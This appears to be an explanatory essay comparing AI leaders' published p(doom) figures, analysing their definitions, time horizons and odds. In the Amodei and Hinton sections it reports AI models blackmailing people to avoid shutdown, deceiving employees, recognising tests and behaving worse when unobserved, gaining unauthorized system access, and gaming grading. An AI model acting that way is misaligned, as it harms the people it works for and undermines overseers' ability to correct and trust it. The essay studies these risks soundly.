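# AI Leaders' Public p(doom) Figures Compared with Eliezer Yudkowsky's Near-Certainty

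## What each p(doom) figure refers to, and how to compare them

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent catastrophe. The expression seems to date from 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. Researchers later adopted it as shorthand. Most of the figures reflect the worry that someone will build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, and alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

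The best-known estimates range from near zero to near 100%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about advanced AI for two decades, puts the probability close to 100%. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has given figures of roughly 10% to 25%, as have Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind say only that the number is above zero. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, puts it near zero.

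Most people first encountered this habit in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that the risk from present models is low, but that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning it (quoted at length in Fox Business, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*).

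Coxon's thread passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and notes that the size of an audience is not evidence for a claim. Hubinger's number was neither new nor high for his field, but it was unusually complete because it came with an outcome (all humans dead) and a time horizon (ten years). *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) soon restated it as a chance of destruction "by 2030", which cuts the horizon from ten years to about four. Coxon had written of "the end of the decade", which is easy to confuse with ten years.

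### Seven statements and their origins

Published lists of p(doom) figures are a poor place to start, because their compilers copy from one another and drop the context. The campaign group PauseAI warns readers of its own *List of p(doom) values* that speakers use different definitions and often leave out the time period. Bengio appears in such lists at both 20% and 50%, and both numbers are in his original interview, with Australia's ABC News in July 2023. His p(doom) was the 20% figure, as he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at "around, like, 20 per cent". The 50% was one input to that estimate, the chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade. Another input was a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale.

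Yudkowsky's 99.5% comes from a September 2025 *New York Times* profile, whose text appears in DT Next's *DoomsdAI*. The reporter recalls Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting, which he does not date, that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. Amodei told Axios the same month that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase repeated in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Altman gave his answer in a video interview in October 2025, and Hassabis gave his on a podcast in February 2024. LeCun's "below 0.01%" is usually cited to an April 2024 news article rather than an interview, and it comes with the claim that doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he has more recently called any such guess a wild one, while adding that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear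 Holocaust".

In the table, "not stated" means that the remark as quoted leaves the matter open.

| Person | Figure or words | Date | Outcome meant | Time horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 99.5% | Published September 2025, said earlier | AI kills the listener (and, by implication, everyone) | Not stated | Not stated in the remark; his book title begins "If Anyone Builds It" |
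| Amodei | 25%; elsewhere 10–25% | September 2025 for the 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Repeatedly, 2024 to 2026 | AI wipes out humanity; in some interviews, AI takes control | Varies: not stated, 20 years, or "coming decades" | Not stated |
| Bengio | About 20% | July 2023 | It "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated for the total; ten years for one input | None: the figure allows for human-level AI not arriving |
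| Altman | Above zero; "big enough to take seriously" | October 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hassabis | Above zero; "worth researching really carefully" | February 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated | Not stated |

The figures in Hinton's row vary the most in what they refer to. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, the 10–20% is the chance that AIs will "wipe us out". In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, it is the chance that they will take over, which some of us might survive. In July 2025 he spoke of a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In September 2026 the BBC asked him about the claim that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and he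 called 10% a reasonable enough estimate and 1% a silly one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), reports that he also shortened his horizon in that interview. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years off, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. A 10–20% risk is much more alarming over one decade than over several, but a list of p(doom) figures would not show that change.

In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with the AI evaluation group METR, Hinton gave two numbers. His independent impression, based only on his own reasoning, was above 50%. The familiar 10–20% was his all-things-considered estimate, which also gave weight to the views of people who disagree with him. Nobody else in the table has published both kinds of estimate, so it is hard to know which kind the others are reporting.

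### How the definition moves the number

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, gave different figures for different meanings of "doom" in an April 2023 blog post, *My views on "doom"*. He put the probability that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%. He gave about 20% to extinction-scale loss of life and about 20% to AI takeover, and these two overlap. Press coverage and lists then reported his p(doom) as 50%. A reader who takes "doom" to mean that everybody dies would overstate his estimate by a factor of two and a half, and would also miss that all three figures assume someone has built powerful AI.

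Groups of experts also give different figures for different outcomes. PauseAI notes beside its list that in a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 3% and of a lesser AI catastrophe at 12%. Wording can also make answers inconsistent. Nolan reports that when the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question specified humans losing control of AI as the cause. Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first.

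Differences in time horizon are easier to adjust for, at least roughly. If the risk is the same every year, Hinton's 20% over 20 years implies a survival chance of 0.8. The square root of 0.8 is about 0.894, so the risk per decade is a little under 11%, which is close to Hubinger's "above 10%". Constant risk is a doubtful assumption, since most people in this debate expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, but the calculation shows that the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

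### Conditional and unconditional estimates

The condition matters more than anything else in the comparison with Yudkowsky. A conditional estimate is the probability of catastrophe given that something else happens first, here that someone builds superintelligence. An unconditional estimate already allows for the chance that nobody does. If there is no risk without superintelligence, the two are related by a simple product:

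P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence)

If, for example, there is a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, Yudkowsky's 99.5%, read as conditional on superintelligence being built, becomes an unconditional estimate of about 60% (0.6 × 0.995). An unconditional estimate of 10% becomes a conditional one of about 17% (0.10 ÷ 0.6). Putting both figures on the same basis narrows the gap, but it is still very large, at 60% against 10% or 99.5% against 17%. For this conversion alone to close the gap, the person who says 10% would have to believe that superintelligence has only about a one in ten chance of arriving in that period.

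Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is one of Yudkowsky's closest allies. He puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal, but is unsure whether it will arrive within the decade, would give about that estimate, even though it sounds much milder than 99.5%.

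### Measuring the distance in odds

Differences in percentage points are misleading near 0 and 100. Raising p(doom) from 99.5% to 99.95% adds less than half a point but divides the chance of survival by ten. Odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, avoid this problem. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and 99.5% is odds of 199 to 1. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a fixed factor, which is how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio between two people's odds therefore measures how strong the evidence would have to be to move one of them to the other's position.

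Measured by odds, Amodei's higher figure of 25% is a factor of about 600 below Yudkowsky's 99.5% and about 3,300 above LeCun's 0.01%. It is therefore closer to Yudkowsky's figure, although in percentage points it is closer to LeCun's. A figure of 10% is closer to LeCun's even when measured by odds, since it is a factor of about 1,100 above his and about 1,800 below Yudkowsky's. The midpoint is a little over 12%, which falls inside Hinton's range, so the low end of his range is closer to LeCun's figure and the high end is closer to Yudkowsky's.

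These factors depend heavily on the two extreme figures, which are also the least carefully sourced. Lists often give Yudkowsky's figure as "above 95%". At 95% the odds are only 19 to 1, and the odds at Amodei's 25% are then 57 times lower, not 600. The factor of 600 may also come from comparing a conditional estimate with an unconditional one. With the same assumed 60% chance of superintelligence, an unconditional 25% becomes about 42% conditional, and the odds at 99.5% are then about 280 times higher. If we make both estimates unconditional, they are 60% and 25%, and the odds differ by a factor of between four and five. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after someone builds superintelligence.

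### What surveys of researchers add

Comparisons with the wider field usually use AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within the next century. The mean estimate was 14.4% and the median was 5%. The mean was higher because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. Amodei, Hinton and Bengio all gave higher estimates than the typical researcher did in 2023, but their estimates were much closer to that researcher's than Yudkowsky's was.

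The survey is now a historical reference point, since AI systems have changed a great deal since 2023. In a more recent survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, experts estimated the likelihood of "catastrophic harm" between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual. Scribner gives their answers as 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information. Catastrophic harm from false information presumably does not mean extinction, so these percentages are not comparable to a p(doom), and the newer survey does not replace the older one.

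### Whether to use such numbers at all

Some critics think it is a mistake to put a number on p(doom). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what a sensible estimate would even look like. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting respectable by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting to see whether it came true, but Harford observes that this method is unsatisfactory for forecasts of human extinction. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" because a rain forecast draws on physics and long records, while AI has never caused an extinction that could provide a base rate. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that when an alignment scientist says "10%", the public assumes it is an expert measurement.

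The people who give the figures concede much of this. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Hinton's figure "not grounded on science", Hinton answered that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. His comparison shows why a rough number can be good enough for a decision, since most people would still wait for the next bus if the true figure were 1%. It isn't evidence that 10% is right.

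Tetlock's work also weakens the critics' case. He began from the finding that many experts are too vague to be held to account, and "some risk" is that kind of forecast, since it is compatible with both 0.01% and 99.5%. Even a rough number excludes some possibilities and lets us find out whether two people disagree. Harford himself describes a project, with Tetlock's involvement, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of various sizes. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Hubinger's figure is more than twice their figure for 2050, even though it is for a worse outcome and a nearer deadline. The definition and the horizon therefore can't explain the difference, and nobody could have established that if both sides had only called the risk serious.

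## Checking the reasons behind the estimates of Amodei, Hinton and Bengio

Amodei, Hinton and Bengio arrived at their similar figures in different ways. Bengio multiplied several probabilities. Hinton lowered his own, much higher estimate because other people disagreed with it. Amodei doesn't seem to have published any derivation, so his figure is best read as a judgement. The method behind each figure determines what kind of evidence ought to change it.

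### Amodei's range since 2023

Amodei gave his estimate of 10–25% in a podcast interview with the investor Logan Bartlett in October 2023. He meant the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, whether from a malfunctioning model, misuse by people or states, conflict between countries, or a society that can't cope. Only part of his figure is therefore about AI turning against humans, which is Yudkowsky's main worry. If that part were half of 25%, the odds would be 1 to 7, and the odds implied by Yudkowsky's 99.5% would be about 1,400 times as high, instead of 600 times.

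Axios' *Amodei on AI* reports that when Amodei was asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said "I really hate that term". He then gave a 25% chance of a bad outcome and a 75% chance of things going "really, really well". These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between, such as a world that cures many diseases but has lasting mass unemployment. Amodei presumably thinks such outcomes are possible, since he has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. The split looks more like a way of conveying how worried he is than a worked-out forecast.

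The range came up again in June 2026, in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. According to a summary published with the transcript of the long version, Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei reaffirmed a 10–25% chance of "civilizational collapse" at 1:05:49. The shorter cut, Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, includes the same exchange, and in it Chang supplies both the numbers and the phrase. Amodei neither repeats nor disputes them. He says that "that probability" comes from a simple recipe of the technology itself, many countries, and many companies, with new ones appearing wherever there is a gap. His reply can fairly be read as accepting the range, but "civilizational collapse" is not his definition of the outcome.

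Amodei's answer does show that he thinks much of the risk comes from competition. He compared Anthropic to an airline that could be ten times safer than its rivals and still be unable to promise that it would never crash. That is a reason to prefer a careful company to a careless one, but not to put the total risk at 10–25%.

### Why he rejects inevitability and still sees a danger

Amodei explained his reasons more fully in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses in a data center, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He accepts that they would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if they chose to, so the question is whether they would.

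The pessimistic answer relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would all find survival, resources and power useful. On this view, a model trained on a huge variety of tasks learns that gaining power helps with many of them, then applies that lesson to the real world at humanity's expense. Amodei objects that people who call this outcome inevitable are mistaking "a vague conceptual argument" for a proof. They assume that a model single-mindedly pursues one coherent goal by whatever means work best. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much messier than that. Models absorb many humanlike personas from the human writing they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these personas instead of creating a new goal. A model with a decent persona might not seek power even when power would be useful.

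Amodei takes the danger seriously because personas can also go wrong. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs in science fiction, take a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or develop something like paranoia. He cites laboratory experiments in which Claude, Anthropic's model, deceived Anthropic employees after being trained on data that suggested the company was evil, and blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. Testing may not catch such problems before release, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of its tests as tests. When researchers altered the internals of a test model to make it think it wasn't being evaluated, it behaved worse.

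These arguments are good reasons to reject certainty, but they don't justify an estimate of 10–25%, because an argument for doom that falls short of proof can still make doom very likely. Amodei thinks that training probably contains a vast number of hidden traps. If there were 20 independent traps, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18%. With 100 such traps, it would be about 63%. His account of how things go wrong is compatible with either number.

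Events later in 2026 also weakened his claim that models aren't single-minded. In July a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Amodei himself described them as acting like "a fanatically devoted collective". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which the company's own models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It attributes them to poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Both cases look more like the pessimists' goal-driven agent than Amodei's January account would suggest, though neither shows a model seeking power for its own sake.

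### Whether the figure moved when he called for a slowdown

Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The same month, he called the pace of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*.

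In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted it.

He doesn't seem to have attached a new probability to either step. His last known range is the one he accepted in June, when he also called himself "increasingly optimistic", according to the full-length version in Moconomy's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). By his own account, the news then got worse. If what he learned over the summer was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, then by Bayes' rule his odds should double, which would move 10–25% to about 18–40%.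 He might answer that the slowdown offsets this, or that he had expected such events all along. But his range has stayed the same through three years of very rapid change, which suggests that he isn't revising it as evidence comes in. It is also so wide that his estimate could shift a good deal without leaving it, since the odds at 25% are three times those at 10%.

Amodei doesn't treat a p(doom) figure as a forecast because he thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", and he thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly calls a single p(doom) defeatist and recommends several probabilities, one for each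 way society could respond.

If we take this seriously, Amodei's figure is an average over good and bad choices. If "very small" means 2% and humanity has an even chance of choosing well, the risk after bad choices must be 48% for the overall risk to be 25%. Evidence about whether companies and governments will choose well should therefore move his number most.

Amodei's critics doubt his claim of "very small" risk. He had written in September that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also denies that we are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On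 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### Testing his reliance on alignment training

The technical part of Amodei's optimism depends largely on a bet that good behavior learned in training will carry over to situations the training didn't cover. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document that explains the values and character the company wants it to have. In January, Amodei wrote that training at the level of character "generalizes well". He set a goal for 2026 of training Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of the constitution. Superintelligence would face many situations that nobody could rehearse, so his approach can work only if the training does generalize.

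*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) supports him up to a point. It used a test that places a model in a fictional dilemma where it can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in some versions. Training older models on a different situation, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, cut the models' own misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test.

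In the same study, when Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on cases resembling the test, its test scores improved but results from separate audits of its behavior did not. A model can therefore pass a test without becoming better behaved in general. A perfect score is also harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes misbehavior harder to catch by reading what a model writes.

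The two findings are compatible. Kutasov's team showed that some kinds of training can generalize widely, and Lindsey's point is that training often doesn't. Lindsey's point matters more for Amodei's bet, because a method that works only sometimes is not enough when a single failure could be catastrophic. Amodei allowed for this in January, when he wrote that there was no way to be sure the training would hold up and that Anthropic needed several independent safeguards. Still, evidence from his own company now contradicts the more hopeful half of what he wrote, which should raise his estimate.

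### Hinton's two estimates

When an interviewer asked Hinton in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was somewhere between 0 and 100%, then would say only that it was "not inconceivable" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). By June 2024 he had two estimates, above 50% on his own reasoning and 10–20% after deferring to others.

He didn't explain exactly how he got from one to the other, but we can work out how much weight he must have given his own view. If he took a weighted average, then

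public estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average of others

where w is the weight on his own view. Suppose his own estimate is 50%, the others average 5%, and his public estimate is 15%, the middle of his range. Then 0.15 = 0.50w + 0.05(1 − w), so w = 0.10 ÷ 0.45, or about 22%. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Own estimate | Average of others | Public estimate | Weight on own view |
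|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 5% | 15% | 22% |
| 50% | 5% | 20% | 33% |
| 70% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 14.4% | 15% | 2% |

The 5% and 14.4% are the median and mean from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. If Hinton had the mean in mind, he gave his own reasoning almost no weight. The weight also depends on the method of averaging. Many forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, because ordinary averaging handles very small probabilities badly. With that method, his own view has a weight of about 41% in the second row's case.

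If we take the 22% weight on Hinton's own view at face value, his public estimate would rise only to about 24% even if he became privately convinced that catastrophe was 90% likely, assuming nobody else changed their mind. Complete certainty would raise it only to about 26%. If his own view stayed the same but the average of the others' estimates doubled from 5% to 10%, his public estimate would rise to about 19%. We can therefore infer little from a stable 10–20% about whether his own view has changed since 2024.

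Hinton has some reason to defer so much to others, since nobody has a track record of predicting what superintelligence will do, and disagreement from well-informed people is some evidence of a mistake. But many of the people he defers to may have thought about the question much less than he has. Also, if each expert publishes a figure already adjusted toward the others, anyone who averages those figures counts the same opinions several times. Hinton's figure above 50% is therefore better for a reader who is averaging experts' opinions, while his 10–20% is better for a reader who wants his advice.

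The choice between Hinton's two figures makes a large difference to the comparison with Yudkowsky, who presumably isn't deferring to anyone. The odds at 99.5% are about 1,100 times the odds at 15%, the midpoint of Hinton's 10–20% range, but at most 199 times the odds at his independent impression of more than 50%. Each side has an incentive to quote the number that suits it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Hinton's "more than 50 percent" and leaves out the 10–20%. It also corrects his claim, in the same video, that Yudkowsky was 99.999% sure, and calls that level of confidence insane.

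Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that such numbers are wild guesses. That applies to both of his estimates, because careful averaging can't make a guess precise. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he gave his view without giving a number, saying that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano said at the same event that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If Hinton gives weight to what people like Christiano think, such warnings should raise his public figure.

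### Bengio's calculation

Of the three, only Bengio has shown his arithmetic. His 2023 inputs, a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance of a large-scale attack on humanity, multiply to at least 25%, which is already more than the 20% he reported. The missing step is defense. He thought that humanity had a good chance of holding off such attacks, and put it at maybe 50%. The calculation is then

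0.5 × (more than 0.5) × 0.5 = more than 12.5%

The result can't exceed 25%, even if an attack were certain. To get exactly 20%, the chance of an attack would have to be 80%. Bengio didn't give an exact figure for that chance, and each input to his calculation was a judgement.

Bengio showed his inputs, so we can see that his 20% estimate depends heavily on the first, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2033. If human-level AI does arrive by then, the same reasoning puts the risk at 40% (0.20 ÷ 0.5). Raising the chance of arrival to 90% and keeping his other inputs gives 36%. The calculation also leaves out any danger from human-level AI that arrives after 2033, so it understates the risk over all time. At 40%, Bengio's odds are about 300 times lower than Yudkowsky's, compared with about 800 times at 20%.

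Bengio doesn't seem to have redone the calculation in public, and by 2025 he was making an argument that doesn't need it. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that October that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it was unacceptable. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes the same argument with a 5% chance, concluding that this would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field.

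In January 2026 Bengio told *Fortune* that he had become more optimistic by a big margin, for a technical reason. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It could estimate whether an action proposed by another AI is likely to cause harm, and block the action if so. If the system works and companies use it, it would lower the chance of an attack and raise the chance of stopping one. Nobody has yet shown that it works on the most capable models.

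Bengio argues that even a 1% risk is too much. This is a strong argument against anyone who thinks a low p(doom) settles the matter, but it is a weaker guide to what to do, because stopping has risks and drawbacks of its own. Amodei, who accepts a risk of up to 25% and keeps building, thinks a pause would deprive people of cures and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He judges a policy by how much it would reduce the danger compared with the alternatives, which a p(doom) figure doesn't measure.

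## Judging Altman's and Hassabis's unquantified answers and LeCun's near-zero estimate

Altman and Hassabis run Anthropic's two best-known rivals, and both say only that the risk is above zero, which would be true at 1% or at 50%. Listeners will usually guess that the speaker means something small, since a person who believed 50% would normally say so. That guess is less reliable when the speaker is a chief executive whose customers, investors and regulators are listening.

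Altman's other phrase from October 2025, "big enough to take seriously", could describe even LeCun's 0.01% estimate, because that probability would mean 800,000 expected deaths.

### Altman's answers since 2015

Altman's early remarks were more alarming. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", with great companies along the way (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman on the dichotomy*). Taken literally, "probably" means more than 50%. His later warnings described how bad the outcome could be without saying how likely it was. In January 2023 he said that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*). A month later he wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm to the world" (quoted in Shin, 2023).

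Altman came closest to an estimate in July 2026, when a reporter on Capitol Hill asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he said "very low" and refused to give even a range. This is more informative than "above zero" because it suggests an upper limit. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of 0–10%. If Altman meant something similar, his estimate was no higher than the low end of Amodei's and Hinton's ranges.

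Five weeks later he sounded more worried. He told Axios that models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (Allen 2026, *Axios interview*). In the same conversation he said that things had "gone quite well so far" and that he didn't want to sound "too doomer", an informal and often hostile label for people who think AI catastrophe likely. He also expected safety work to set the pace of OpenAI's releases from then on. None of this contradicts "very low", but it is hard to be confident that a risk is very low when the situation is unfamiliar.

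After Coxon's resignation, an interviewer from *Fortune* asked Altman whether there was a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction by the end of the decade. He replied that he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, but that even a 10% risk would be unacceptable, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026) reports that he also said he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* notes that Altman also accepted that AI could escape human control.

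We can't infer that Altman puts the risk below 10% just because OpenAI is still building. A developer might believe that the risk is 20% if his company continues and 25% if it leaves the field to less careful rivals, and continue for that reason. Altman's promise to stop makes the inference somewhat stronger, but a 10% limit is useless to someone who can't tell whether the risk is above or below it. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he instead says OpenAI shouldn't train or deploy a model without a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the company can control and monitor the model and that the model does what people intend. This is a reasonable way to make decisions without a p(doom), provided that someone other than the developer can reject the case.

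Altman also worries about dangers other than extinction. In an October 2025 interview, he was more concerned about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. In August 2026, he criticized people so nervous about the risks that they would give up a lot of liberty for safety, according to TechRadar. We couldn't learn from a p(doom) figure how he weighs these dangers against extinction.

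### Hassabis and the 2023 statement

Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he gives no p(doom) figure because it would imply precision that nobody has. He said the risk was definitely non-zero and probably non-negligible. "Non-negligible" is slightly stronger than "above zero", the phrase he used in his February 2024 interview, and it seems to put him at odds with LeCun, but it is consistent with 1%, 10% or 50%.

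Hassabis does give probabilities for other uncertain events. In a January 2026 conversation with Amodei, transcribed in *Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026), he stood by his estimate of a 50% chance that AI will match all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. That figure isn't precise either. He could reply that people can eventually check a forecast about dates, whereas nobody would be around to check a forecast of extinction if it came true. But lack of precision is a better argument for giving a wide range, as Amodei does, than for giving no estimate.

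In the same conversation, Hassabis said that self-improving AI carries risks, that minimum international safety standards were "vitally needed", and that a slightly slower pace might be good. Someone who holds these views takes the danger seriously, but could put p(doom) at either 2% or 40%.

Both men also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and gives no probability or deadline. Amodei, Bengio and Hinton signed it too, and Hinton's own reasoning later put him above 50%. Signing it therefore only commits someone to thinking that extinction is possible and that the world should work to prevent it. It doesn't imply that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, because a less likely threat can deserve equal priority if people have done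 less about it.

### LeCun's changing figures

LeCun has stated his estimate in several ways that aren't equivalent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a 2023 post in which he gave a figure below 1%. The figure below 0.01% and the asteroid comparison date from April 2024. Scribner cites his April 2026 remark that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

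LeCun's asteroid comparison implies a much lower probability than his 0.01% figure. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century, which is a hundred times lower than 0.01%. The nuclear comparison probably allows a higher probability than 0.01%. Someone who puts the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century at 10% could agree with LeCun's 2026 statement and still have a p(doom) of 1%. LeCun may not have changed his mind, but his latest statement no longer commits him to 0.01%.

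LeCun argues that the risk is low because current language models won't lead to human-level AI, intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate, designers can build future systems around safe objectives, and engineers will make those systems reliable through repeated refinement.

### Language models as a dead end

In February 2023 LeCun called large language models an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. One of his arguments, which he presented in talks that year, is that they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and that their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

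P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has almost no chance. LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. In January 2022 he told Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table.

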